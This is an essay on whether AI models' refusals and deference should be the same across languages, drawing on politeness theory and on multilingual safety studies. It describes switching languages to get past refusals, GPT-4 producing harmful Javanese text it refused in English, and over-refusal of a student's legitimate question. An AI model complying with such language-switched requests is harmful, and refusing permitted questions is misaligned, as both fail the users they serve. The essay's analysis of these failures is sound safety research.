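# Should a Model's Refusals and Deference Look the Same in Every Language It Speaks?

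## What it means for a model to behave the same in two languages

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can converse in dozens of languages, but their behaviour varies with the language. A model may refuse a request in English but grant it in Japanese, or grant it in both languages but sound confident in one answer and doubtful in the other. Developers publish documents on how they want their models to behave, but have so far given little guidance on such differences. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its constitution for Claude does not specify how expressed values should vary by language, while OpenAI has said that localization may change language or tone but not substance. Whether a developer should forbid the differences, require them or allow only some depends on what counts as the same behaviour.

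### One request, two answers

Suppose one user types, "Please find out where my classmate from high school lives now," and another types the same thing in Japanese: 高校の同級生が今どこに住んでいるか調べてください。 The request is borderline because the person asking may want to send a wedding invitation or may be stalking the classmate, and nothing in the message shows which.

The two answers can differ at three layers, similar to those *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to code refusals. One is the decision whether to help. If the model politely refuses in English but gives the address in Japanese, anyone who speaks both languages can get past the refusal by switching.

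The model may decline in both languages but give different reasons. It may tell the English user that giving out a private address could put the classmate in danger, and tell the Japanese user that it has no access to address records. The users will probably then act differently. The Japanese user may come back with a copy of the alumni directory, thinking that access was the only obstacle. The reason given also affects who is blamed for the refusal. As Li and colleagues point out, a plea of inability puts the blame on the speaker, an appeal to rules puts it on an outside authority, and a moral objection puts it on the person who asked.

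The wording can vary even when the decision and the reason are the same. The English answer might be "I can't help find a private person's home address." The Japanese answer might open with an apology and end by calling the search "difficult" (難しい), which someone reading a literal English translation could take as a promise to try harder. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives a similar example. Asked whether a report will be ready by five, an American employee might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might express the same doubt by saying "It is possible".

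A model can't word its refusals identically in every language. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi relates the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's example of the sentence "Today is Saturday". A Japanese speaker has to end it with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each ending implies a different relationship to the listener. If even that sentence has no neutral form, a refusal certainly has none. A Japanese refusal as blunt as the English one might be just as clear but much ruder. Refusing the same way in both languages can therefore only mean having the same effect, and somebody has to choose which effect that is.

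A model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so researchers usually compare refusal rates, the share of a fixed set of prompts that a model refuses. But a model can have the same refusal rate in two languages and still make different decisions. If it refuses 20 prompts out of 100 in English and a different 20 in Japanese, the rates match but its decisions differ on 40 prompts. Researchers can compare the reasons and wording of refusals only on the prompts that the model refuses in both languages.

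### From a specification to behaviour

A specification is a developer's published description of how it wants its model to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, leaves out most of how OpenAI produces it, and is written mainly for people. The Model Spec combines hard rules that users cannot override with defaults, such as tone, that they can. It also includes short sample replies. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the approved reply starts on the plan, and a reply that opens by raising ethical questions counts as a violation. A specification can therefore govern how a model talks as well as whether it helps. But the sample replies are in English, so a reader has to guess what the approved one would sound like in Japanese.

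To train a model to follow such a document, a developer starts with one that has learned to predict text from an enormous collection. The developer gathers prompts, has people or other models grade the answers against the document, and adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more likely. The developer then tests the model on further prompts. When a user writes in, the model normally responds from patterns it learned in training rather than by looking up the relevant rule.

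OpenAI lists several reasons why its released models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the text or accidentally contradict it. Two other reasons bear directly on language. No training process covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong when the situation changes. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers, helps with this, though OpenAI does not consider it a complete solution.

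A developer might train a model, mostly on English prompts, to protect private addresses such as the classmate's. The model may learn the general principle, or it may learn to decline whenever certain English phrases appear. It would pass the English tests either way, so the developer would need prompts in another language to find out which it had learned.

There is reason to think the gap is real. Models first learn mostly from English text, and Tenzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models expressed different values when asked the same question in English and in Japanese. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports that in tests across 16 languages, the effect of safety interventions could reverse depending on the language. Those tests involved groups of AI agents interacting with one another, so they suggest that a single assistant's refusals might also vary by language but don't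 measure how much.

### Refusing, hedging and deferring

Several terms in this debate have loose everyday meanings, and studies that use them differently can seem to disagree when they do not. The table gives each term a fixed meaning.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A response that does not deliver what the user asked for, whether or not it says so openly | The user wants the classmate's address, and the model offers tips on writing to old friends |
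| Partial compliance | A response that delivers a recognizable part of what the user asked for | The model names the classmate's town and withholds the street |
| Over-refusal | Refusing a request that is harmless | The model declines to give the address of the town hall |
| Hedge | An expression that lowers the stated certainty of a claim | "This is probably the same person." |
| Deference | Going along with what the user wants or believes | The user wants the letter to open with a joke, and the model obliges |
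| Sycophancy | Deference at the expense of truth or of the user's interests | The user insists that two records belong to one person, and the model agrees although the birth dates differ |

Whether a response is a refusal depends on what it delivers. A model has complied if it says it cannot help but then gives the requested information, and it has refused if it answers a safer question instead, though an inattentive user may not notice. Deference and sycophancy are harder to tell apart from the response alone, because "You're right" can be either. To classify it, a researcher has to know whether the user was right or what was lost by agreeing.

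### Face, and what a refusal does to it

Pragmatics, the study of what people do with words in context beyond their literal meaning, offers an explanation of why people soften refusals, starting with the concept of face. In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Goffman (1967) defined face as the "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the part that others take that person to be playing. A person who loses face feels ashamed, and most people dislike watching that happen to somebody else, so people in a conversation generally accept the roles that others have chosen. Goffman noted that this acceptance need not be sincere, and that people pay lip service to judgments they do not share. This is ordinary tact between acquaintances, but it would be close to sycophancy in a model that people consult for facts.

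The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a general theory of politeness on this idea. Their *Universals in language usage* (1978) uses evidence from three unrelated languages to propose a model meant to hold for all languages. In *The argument*, a chapter of the later book version, they divide face into two kinds. Negative face is a person's claim to freedom of action and freedom from imposition. Positive face is the self-image that a person wants others to appreciate and approve of. They call an utterance that endangers either one a face-threatening act.

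A refusal threatens both negative and positive face. When a user asks for the classmate's address, refusing blocks their plan, which threatens their negative face, and casts doubt on whether the request was reasonable, which threatens their positive face. Wording that softens the refusal, such as an apology, an excuse or an offered alternative, is called mitigation.

Brown and Levinson ranked the ways of performing a face-threatening act from most to least threatening, partly by directness, meaning how openly an utterance states its purpose. Dimitrova-Galaczi illustrates the ranking with household requests. "Wash the dishes" is the most direct. "How about washing the dishes for us?" appeals to solidarity, "Could you do the dishes?" respects the hearer's freedom, and wondering aloud whether any clean dishes remain only hints at the request. The least threatening option is not to perform the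 act at all. But a speaker who avoids refusing must either stay silent or give in, and an assistant is rarely silent. A model that had learned human politeness too thoroughly could therefore go beyond softening its refusals and comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

How much softening an act needs depends, in the theory, on its weight:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

S is the speaker, here the one who refuses, and H is the hearer, who made the request. D is the social distance between them, which is the same in both directions. P is the hearer's power over the speaker, meaning the degree to which the hearer can impose their own plans and self-image at the speaker's expense. R is how serious an imposition the culture considers the act to be. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) notes that Brown and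 Levinson offered the sum of D, P and R as an approximation.

Some invented numbers, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how the formula works. A school secretary refuses to hand out a former pupil's address, in a culture that ranks such a refusal at R = 2. If the person asking is a close friend (D = 1) with no authority over the secretary (P = 1), the weight is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the secretary can simply say, "No, I can't give you that." If the person asking is the chair of the school's board (P = 5), whom the secretary has met once (D = 4), the weight is 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, and the secretary will apologise, mention the privacy rules and offer to forward a letter. In a culture that ranks the refusal at R = 4, the totals rise to 6 and 13. The secretary refuses in all four cases. Goffman reports a harsher version of the point about power from a senior British civil servant, who said that nobody need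 consider a junior clerk's feelings when the clerk has to go, but that a Permanent Secretary's feelings are "a principal element in the situation".

Culture also affects power and distance, not only R. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, cites an earlier finding that British and Chinese tutors and postgraduates had significantly different ideas of the power and distance between a tutor and a student. If such a familiar relationship varies between cultures, the relationship between a user and an assistant may too, and its power and distance are already unclear. Researchers have taken distance to mean, among other things, frequency of contact and social similarity. Someone who talks to a model every day is close to it by the first measure and about as far from it as possible by the second. Power is also unclear, because a user can order a model to rewrite a paragraph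 ten times but cannot order it to break a hard rule.

The formula has weaknesses that matter for judging models' behavior. Brown and Levinson observe in *Derivative hypotheses*, a later chapter of the book, that an utterance reflects the total weight but does not necessarily show which factor produced it. An apologetic refusal in Japanese therefore does not show whether the model treated the user as a superior or a stranger, or the refusal as a serious matter. The evidence for R is also shaky. Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, tested the theory on people from American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds and found no statistically significant effect of imposition.

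Scholars of Japanese, whose work Dimitrova-Galaczi reviews, raise a deeper objection. Brown and Levinson picture a speaker who weighs the risk and picks a strategy. These scholars argue that much of Japanese politeness consists of recognising one's place relative to others and using the forms that go with it (*wakimae*, or discernment), whatever one wants from the conversation. Dimitrova-Galaczi sides with those who treat strategy and discernment as ends of a continuum, with both present in every language in different proportions. That seems right, and it makes the developer's job harder in Japanese than in English, because training must settle what sort of relationship the model has with the user before the model can choose even a verb ending.

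### Four positions

People who disagree about specifications mostly disagree about which of the three layers may vary, and what they should vary with. One group wants a model to behave identically in every language, as far as grammar permits, so that nobody gets a different answer because they asked in Japanese. Another wants behaviour to follow the culture of each language's speakers, and would let even the decision change where their norms call for it. A third group would compromise by keeping the decision the same everywhere and letting the wording follow local custom. A fourth rejects language as a guide to what people want and would have the model adapt to the individual asking.

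## The case for identical behaviour in every language

In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the term cross-linguistic consistency for the norm that a model should give the same answers in every language. The rival norm, folk-consistency, is that a model should answer in each language as that language's ordinary speakers would. They regard the choice as a policy decision for developers. Four arguments favour cross-linguistic consistency, though not all require the same degree of it.

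### Equal protection

Safeguards protect people from harms such as a stalker finding their address or bad advice in an emergency. A person's claim to that protection does not depend on their native language, so a developer that offers a model in Bengali owes its Bengali users the same safeguards as its English users. Many people are affected. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) notes that Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, yet researchers commonly class it as a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training models.

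Safety research has not kept up with the range of languages people use with models. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field centres on English and that the gap between languages is growing. A later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), cites findings that safeguards weaken sharply in low-resource languages and in messages that mix languages. The affected users have no easy way to find out that their protection is weaker.

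Protecting users equally can still mean giving them different details. A French speaker in Lyon who needs a domestic violence hotline needs a different number from a French speaker in Montreal. The number depends on the country rather than the language, so someone who wants identical behaviour across languages can accept this difference.

### The weakest language

Someone who wants dangerous help can choose which language to ask in. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in each of 19 languages and 60% in a twentieth. Its average refusal rate is about 97%, but anyone with a translation tool can ask in the twentieth language and get help 40% of the time. Against such a person, the model's refusal rate is at best

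min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

where r₁ to rₙ are its refusal rates in the n languages it understands. The true figure can be lower still, because different requests may slip through in different languages. If a model refuses 90 requests out of 100 in both Thai and Finnish but lets through a different ten in each, a person who tries both languages gets help with 20.

The argument is strongest for catastrophic harms, because a weapon built with help obtained in one language can kill speakers of any other. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum points out that attackers do not all work in English and that some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so tests in English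 alone can understate how much help a model would give. Yet most multilingual safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test prompts, cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

Since no developer can test every language thoroughly, the Forum suggests full testing in a set of priority languages, basic testing in others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. It recommends covering more languages when testing attempts to bypass safeguards, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary users do. It also wants native speakers and technical experts to help design and grade the tests, since translated English prompts can miss local harms. Developers, it recommends, should report results for each language separately.

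A safety floor requires less than identical behaviour. A model that refused 99% of dangerous requests in English and all of them in Thai could meet it. The safety argument also weakens as the stakes fall, since there is little danger in a model writing a rude limerick in Finnish but not in English.

### Predictability

A person who speaks several languages will generally answer a question the same way in each, and *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses that expectation as a standard for models. Some models fall well short of it. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models the Swiss government's texts on 48 referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and asked them to vote yes or no. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8%, but Mistral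 Large did so on only 50%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although the Romansh figure is based on about 28 answers because the model refused the other questions.

Such differences might be defensible if they reflected what speakers of each language think. Barmettler checked whether the models' answers in German and French diverged on the same votes as the German- and French-speaking cantons did. The test found no such pattern, though with only 48 votes it could have missed a modest one. When a model gave a French-speaking citizen a different answer than it gave a German-speaking neighbour, the difference therefore probably came from how the model happens to handle French rather than from what French speakers think.

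A rule of identical behaviour is easy for an auditor to check. The auditor translates the prompts, compares the answers, and counts any difference in substance as a fault. If the specification lets behaviour follow local culture, the auditor has to decide whether each difference is a legitimate adaptation or a failure of training, and the developer can always claim it is an adaptation. Under either rule, the auditor needs separate results for each language. After reviewing 37 benchmarks, Mustafa and Wu warn that a single combined score can hide differences between languages.

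Translation complicates this check. Mizumoto and colleagues describe a survey about a person who has never skied but has learned how from textbooks and videos. Asked whether this person knows how to ski, 68% of Japanese speakers said yes, against 19% of English speakers. The pattern reversed for someone who had gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training: 79% of English speakers said that the person knew how to sing well, against 17% of Japanese speakers. Mizumoto and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the English and Japanese concepts of knowing how, so "yes" in one language and "no" in the other could both be correct. An auditor who compared only the yes or no would record a fault where there was none. The model can avoid the problem by saying that the person has studied skiing but never tried it, which is true in both languages.

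Their tests also suggest that developers have a choice. In 2024 ChatGPT-4o mostly gave matching answers in English and Japanese to questions like these, while Microsoft's Copilot, built on the same underlying model, mostly answered as speakers of each language do. Mizumoto and colleagues attribute the difference to the two companies' further training, though they cannot tell whether either company intended it.

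### Answers that are right wherever anyone asks

The remaining argument is that some answers are right or wrong in any language. If a man hits his wife during a quarrel, the violence is not her fault. A model that said so in English but blamed her in Hindi would be giving its Hindi-speaking users a wrong answer.

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) tested whether models' answers depend on the language of the question. She used 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of what people believe. Some came directly from the survey, and she recast others as requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each of the six languages, including English, for a total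 of 810 answers. The repetition helped her tell effects of language from ordinary variation between runs.

On most questions the answers were very similar. When a woman whose husband had hit her asked whether it was her fault, every model answered no in every language, and they consistently recommended hotlines or support organisations. All of them strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's or that men make better leaders, although many people around the world would agree. When a parent did not "believe in" their son being gay, ChatGPT's advice was almost the same in every language: to listen without judgment and reconsider.

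DeepSeek was the clearest exception. Piper asked what to tell a sister who thought it was dangerous to attend a protest against new labour laws. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure the sister. In Chinese, it did this too but also reliably tried to talk the user out of going, and one answer suggested contacting representatives or joining lawful petitions. Restrictions on speech in China, where DeepSeek is based, may explain the difference. The language alone can't be the reason, since ChatGPT was also willing to give advice on protesting when asked in Chinese.

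Refusals also varied by language. The models typically declined to take sides on abortion or the existence of God in every language. But on many borderline questions they refused one or two times out of three in English, sometimes refused in French and less often in Spanish, and generally answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. Piper points out that the amount of training text, which researchers have often found to go with more refusals, does not explain this pattern, since Chinese has plenty.

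Open-ended questions produced more variation than requests to agree or disagree. Asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. But DeepSeek, also asked in Chinese, consistently chose tolerance, which counts against Chinese culture as the explanation. Piper concluded that people should be slow to give cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

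Piper noticed a possible reason for the uniformity when she tried a few questions in Claude's chat window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to reason in English and then translate its answer. If other models do the same, that would help explain why each model's answers are consistent across languages, but she could not check this for OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not publish their reasoning.

Piper welcomes the result. She writes that she is not a cultural relativist and that a model is simply right to say a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son. In her view, people who want a sexist model can train their own. She also likes the idea of everyone living in "a single shared reality" instead of separate bubbles, and gives the example of people on Twitter asking the chatbot Grok whether a claim is true. She still wants models to help users make the best case for and against their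 own views. Her argument is most convincing for facts, because a model that told Arabic and English speakers different things would be misinforming one group. On moral questions, it also requires the shared answer to be a good one. The agreement of three models doesn't establish that, since they may all have learned from much the same text.

### A test that did find differences

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum tested newer models and found that their values shifted with the language. The contributor asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, sampling each topic 20 times in each of four languages. Arabic prompts generally produced lower scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Chinese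 prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality from both larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the smaller models, refused all 20 times in Hindi.

This does not contradict Piper's findings, partly because the two tests measured different things. The scores' standard deviation across languages averaged 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6. A model that scored a topic at 72 in English and 60 in Arabic might well say "agree" both times if Piper asked it to agree or disagree. It might also give a worried parent the same advice in both languages. A 100-point scale picks up shifts too small to change an answer, though they could still affect the tone or emphasis of a longer one.

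Consistency also depends on the topic. In the forum test, answers were comparatively stable on democracy, free speech and gender equality, where Piper also found uniform answers. They shifted most clearly on sex and religion. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, found a similar split on a larger scale. They gave over thirty models survey questions that humans had translated into eight European languages. On some questions, all the models gave the same answer in every language. On others, the answers depended on the language, even in models that were otherwise consistent.

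Piper had wondered whether earlier studies found more variation because they tested weaker models. Capability seems to help on tests of knowledge. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models are more consistent across languages, though less so in culturally sensitive subjects than in science and mathematics. But in the forum test the larger models varied slightly more than the smaller ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who want identical behaviour on sex and religion would therefore probably have to train for it rather than wait for better models, and these are the subjects on which their users disagree most.

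### English-speaking norms for everyone?

The hardest objection is that identical behaviour would in practice mean English-speaking behaviour. Models learn mostly from English text, and if they also reason in English, requiring every language to match will tend to make the others match English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) provides evidence for this. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas as users from ten countries might pose them, on subjects such as arranged marriage and care for ageing parents. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with World Values Survey results for each country. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey predicted. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at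 1.85 points, followed by India at 0.82. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey predicted.

The size of these gaps is doubtful, because the survey did not ask about the same dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata compared advice on arranged marriage, for example, with how acceptable people in each country find divorce. National averages are also a questionable standard for advice to one person. The dilemma with the widest gap involved a newly married woman whose husband expects her to leave her job, and who says she does not want to give up her career. A model that helps her keep it may be imposing individualist values, or may only be following her stated wishes. Nigeria had the largest gap of any country, but the Nigerian users in the study wrote in English, so a specification that let behaviour vary by language would not have reduced it.

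The main reply to the objection is that a norm's origin does not make it wrong. Daughters deserve schooling as much as sons even if a model learned this mainly from English text, and the norm benefits girls whatever language they speak. Piper grants that her own society's perspective is not neutral, but she thinks nobody can build an unbiased model, since removing some biases introduces others. Identical behaviour also does not have to take the model's behaviour in English as the standard. A developer could consult speakers of many languages about a contested norm and apply the result to everyone, including English speakers.

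This reply defeats the objection as a general argument, but developers must still defend each norm on its merits, and some will be easier to defend than others. Another dilemma came from an eldest child with a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who are struggling at home. There is no obviously right answer, and a model that always favoured the career would be presenting a preference as good advice. Even having the model set out the considerations in every language and leave the decision to the user would not be neutral. On a separate 5-point scale for personal autonomy, the models' advice averaged about 4.6, because they framed nearly every dilemma around the individual's choice and wellbeing. Someone who believes the family should make such decisions would see that framing as another English-speaking norm, and a developer that kept it would have to argue that individuals should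 make these decisions themselves.

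## The case for behaviour adapted to each language's culture

People who want models to adapt to the culture of each language may be making one of two claims. The modest claim is that a model should adapt its manner and its local facts, such as how directly it speaks, which customs it mentions and which phone numbers it gives. The strong claim is that it should also adapt its values and its refusal thresholds, so that it could go along with a joke about religion in Dutch but refuse the same joke in Urdu. Much of the evidence that seems to favour the strong claim supports only the modest one.

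### Manner and local facts

The same words can mean different things in different languages. For example, a Japanese speaker can refuse by calling something "difficult". A model that used the same wording in every language would therefore behave differently across them, so adapting the wording can fairly be called the more consistent approach.

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same twelve prompts in six European languages. Baluta ran each prompt three times in each language, which produced 216 answers. One prompt began "They said it would be better if we didn't come" and asked what to do, without explaining who "they" were or what the event was. In German, Claude asked for clarification all three times before it would give any advice. In French, it acknowledged that the situation was painful and then offered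 guidance. In Italian and Romanian, it settled on an interpretation and gave practical tips.

Baluta attributes these differences to each language's norms of conversation, such as a German preference for precision. This explanation is plausible, but Baluta alone assessed the answers, and nobody asked German speakers whether they liked being questioned. The paper also describes the Spanish answers in two incompatible ways, once as going straight to advice and once as laying out several interpretations and asking for more information.

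The evidence on local facts is easier to judge. When a prompt called for emotional support, Claude recommended professional help in all six languages but gave a phone number only in German, for the crisis line Telefonseelsorge. As with the hotlines in Lyon and Montreal, someone who wants identical behaviour can accept local numbers, so the fault lies in Claude's responses in the other five languages, which gave only general advice.

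Another prompt asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers left out the *parastas* (an Orthodox memorial service), the *pomană* (food given away in the dead person's memory) and *coliva* (the sweet boiled wheat that mourners share). Baluta, whose Romanian is close to native, thought they read like a competent translation of an English template. Yet Claude could draw on Romanian culture in other contexts. When Baluta asked for a description of a rainy afternoon in a city, the Romanian version compared umbrellas to mushrooms blooming after rain, a folk image that the English versions lacked.

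The modest claim is most convincing here, because the Romanian mourning advice was accurate and inoffensive but less useful than a neighbour's would have been, and improving it requires no change in the model's values. However, adapting answers to a culture risks stereotyping. Claude used darts in German, wine tasting in Romanian and apartment prices in French to explain how a neural network learns, and Baluta warns that such choices may reflect only the most common associations with each country. Advice about a *parastas*, an Orthodox memorial service, may also be of no use to a Romanian-speaking Baptist.

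### English defaults are a culture too

Most models take their default behaviour from English text, so leaving out local customs does not make them neutral. In Calcalist's *AI's “English-washing” problem*, Denisa Reshef Kera, a professor at Bar-Ilan University who studies AI governance, fears that models "will make us sound and think in English". In her experiments, models with little fine-tuning gave culturally distinct answers in different languages, and further training to make them behave well tended to reduce the differences.

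Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, five times each, and compared its answers with the averages of 90 countries. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree most, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether men make better leaders. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with those of Libya (0.28). The United States ranked only 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude fell outside the range of all the national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10, while the national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02.

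Claude sits at the liberal end of human opinion, as many people do. Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions that no human population holds, but this compares Claude's answers with country averages. A country's average can reach 10 only if everybody there answers 10, so any individual Dane who answers 10 is also outside the range of those averages.

The study then turned each question into a request for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. In one request, a father from a traditional family asks what to do now that his 19-year-old son has told him he is gay. Naming a country hardly affected the substance of the advice. It made no detectable difference in three-quarters of the comparisons, and in the rest the advice moved towards that country's average 60% of the time. Claude left the matter to the user's culture or values in only 3.5%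 of its answers. It made clear recommendations most often on gender and family, in 80% of its answers, compared with 13% on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

Pourdavood suggests that the constitution contributes to this pattern. It includes an instruction to choose the "least discriminatory" response, and a model that applies such an instruction consistently will end up at the far end of a survey scale. But the training text pushes the model in the same direction, and the study cannot separate the two influences. It also doesn't show what a change of language would do, because every prompt was in English. Pourdavood mainly recommends that people from more parts of the world help write such documents, but a developer could follow this advice and still apply the resulting document identically in every language.

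In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) to agree or disagree with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, in both English and Chinese. They scored the answers on six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised for comparing national cultures, such as how readily people accept unequal power. The answers differed by the model's country of origin. For instance, the American models generally favoured a ban on unpaid internships, while the Chinese ones tended to oppose it.

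Switching language made less difference. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek each shifted significantly on two of the six dimensions, but most comparisons showed no significant change. Negru and colleagues call the shifts "normal", since a model may have learned somewhat different values for each language and its culture. They find the lack of change elsewhere "potentially concerning" because it suggests that a model presents the same cultural profile to everyone, whatever their background.

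That verdict assumes that when a model's answers change with the language, they move towards the speakers' culture. But in one of their own results, DeepSeek was less accepting of unequal power in Chinese than in English (−0.43 against −0.22, on a scale from −2 to 2), although people in China score higher than Americans on this dimension. Some of the shifts may also be artefacts of translation, since the Chinese text came from Google Translate and no Chinese speaker checked it. A specification that merely permitted differences between languages could therefore produce differences that suit nobody. A developer who wants a model to adapt to each culture would have to train it to do so and ask speakers of each language whether the training had worked.

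### Harm that only locals recognise

What counts as harmful also varies from place to place. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, describes a dataset for which native speakers of eight languages wrote prompts that might lead a model to do harm. They labelled each harm "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history, as a caste-based slur does. A safety filter built from English examples may well miss such a slur. Protecting people from local harms need not weaken other protections, because training on local harms also made models better at avoiding global ones.

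In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training designed around English under-protects speakers of other languages and also refuses their requests too often. Their main example is Javanese, which has 83 million speakers. They report that GPT-4 would write text in Javanese echoing the rhetoric of Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, which it refused to write in English. But it declined to help a student who asked about those killings in Javanese, while giving an English speaker a substantive answer to the same question.

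Most of the figures behind the argument come from a 2024 study of GPT-4 in 19 languages. The share of harmful responses rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo. The model followed nearly all ordinary instructions in English, but only about 80% in low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues trace the problem partly to reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. In low-resource languages, these graders picked the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance, so the model could learn little from their scores about what to refuse.

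Lucas and colleagues say that these numbers need replication, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The evidence for over-refusal is also weaker than for under-protection, because a model that fails to follow an instruction in Igbo may have misunderstood it rather than refused. A model that writes hate speech in Javanese is not adapting to Javanese culture, and people who want identical behaviour in every language condemn it as strongly as those who want adapted behaviour.

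Lucas and colleagues go further in their proposed remedy, which would have affected communities specify what counts as harmful in their own setting and developers publish each language's over-refusal rate alongside its rate of successful attacks. Specifying harm would often require only local knowledge. For example, "Don't write slurs" is the same rule in every language, but the model has to learn which words are slurs in each one. The strong claim applies when communities disagree about the rule itself, such as whether mocking a prophet or a king is harmful at all.

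### Must a model endorse a majority's prejudice?

If a model should follow local values, it seems it must follow the bad ones too. In the country with the lowest average, people rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 1.12 out of 10. A model that matched their views would tell the father that his son had done something wrong.

Pourdavood rejects this conclusion, and explicitly denies that Claude should endorse harmful practices or that relativism should override safety. On the pluralist view the study describes, advice should help people cope with the society they live in. A model might warn a gay teenager to be careful whom he tells if he lives where the law punishes homosexuality, and might direct one in Stockholm to a support group. It could do both without suggesting that either teenager had done anything wrong. The model's values are the same in both conversations, and its advice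 differs because the teenagers face different dangers. This is a good answer, but it defends the modest claim, and the relevant fact is the teenager's country rather than the language he types in.

Defenders of adaptation can also say that a culture includes more than the views of its majority. The World Values Survey is the standard measure of cultural values, but *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) describes it as a record of a country's mainstream views, not of all its views. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) records the difference by asking participants both for their own answers and for the answers most people in their culture would give. The gay son belongs to his culture as much as his grandparents do, so a model that adapts to that culture need not give him their opinion, especially when he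 has stated his own. Defenders who make this argument must accept that culture is only a starting assumption, which the model drops as soon as the user says something different.

Lucas and colleagues propose a compromise in which universal rules cover egregious harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for making weapons, and each community defines the rest. But they measure over-refusal against the community's own policy. If that policy treated advice on coming out as illegitimate, a model's refusal to give it would not count as over-refusal. Anyone who thinks the refusal is wrong has to appeal to a standard from outside the community. The principle that every culture's values deserve deference is also an outside standard, since plenty of cultures reject it. The strong claim therefore needs universal limits, and the dispute with those who want identical behaviour is then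 about how many moral questions those limits should cover.

### Speakers and their rulers

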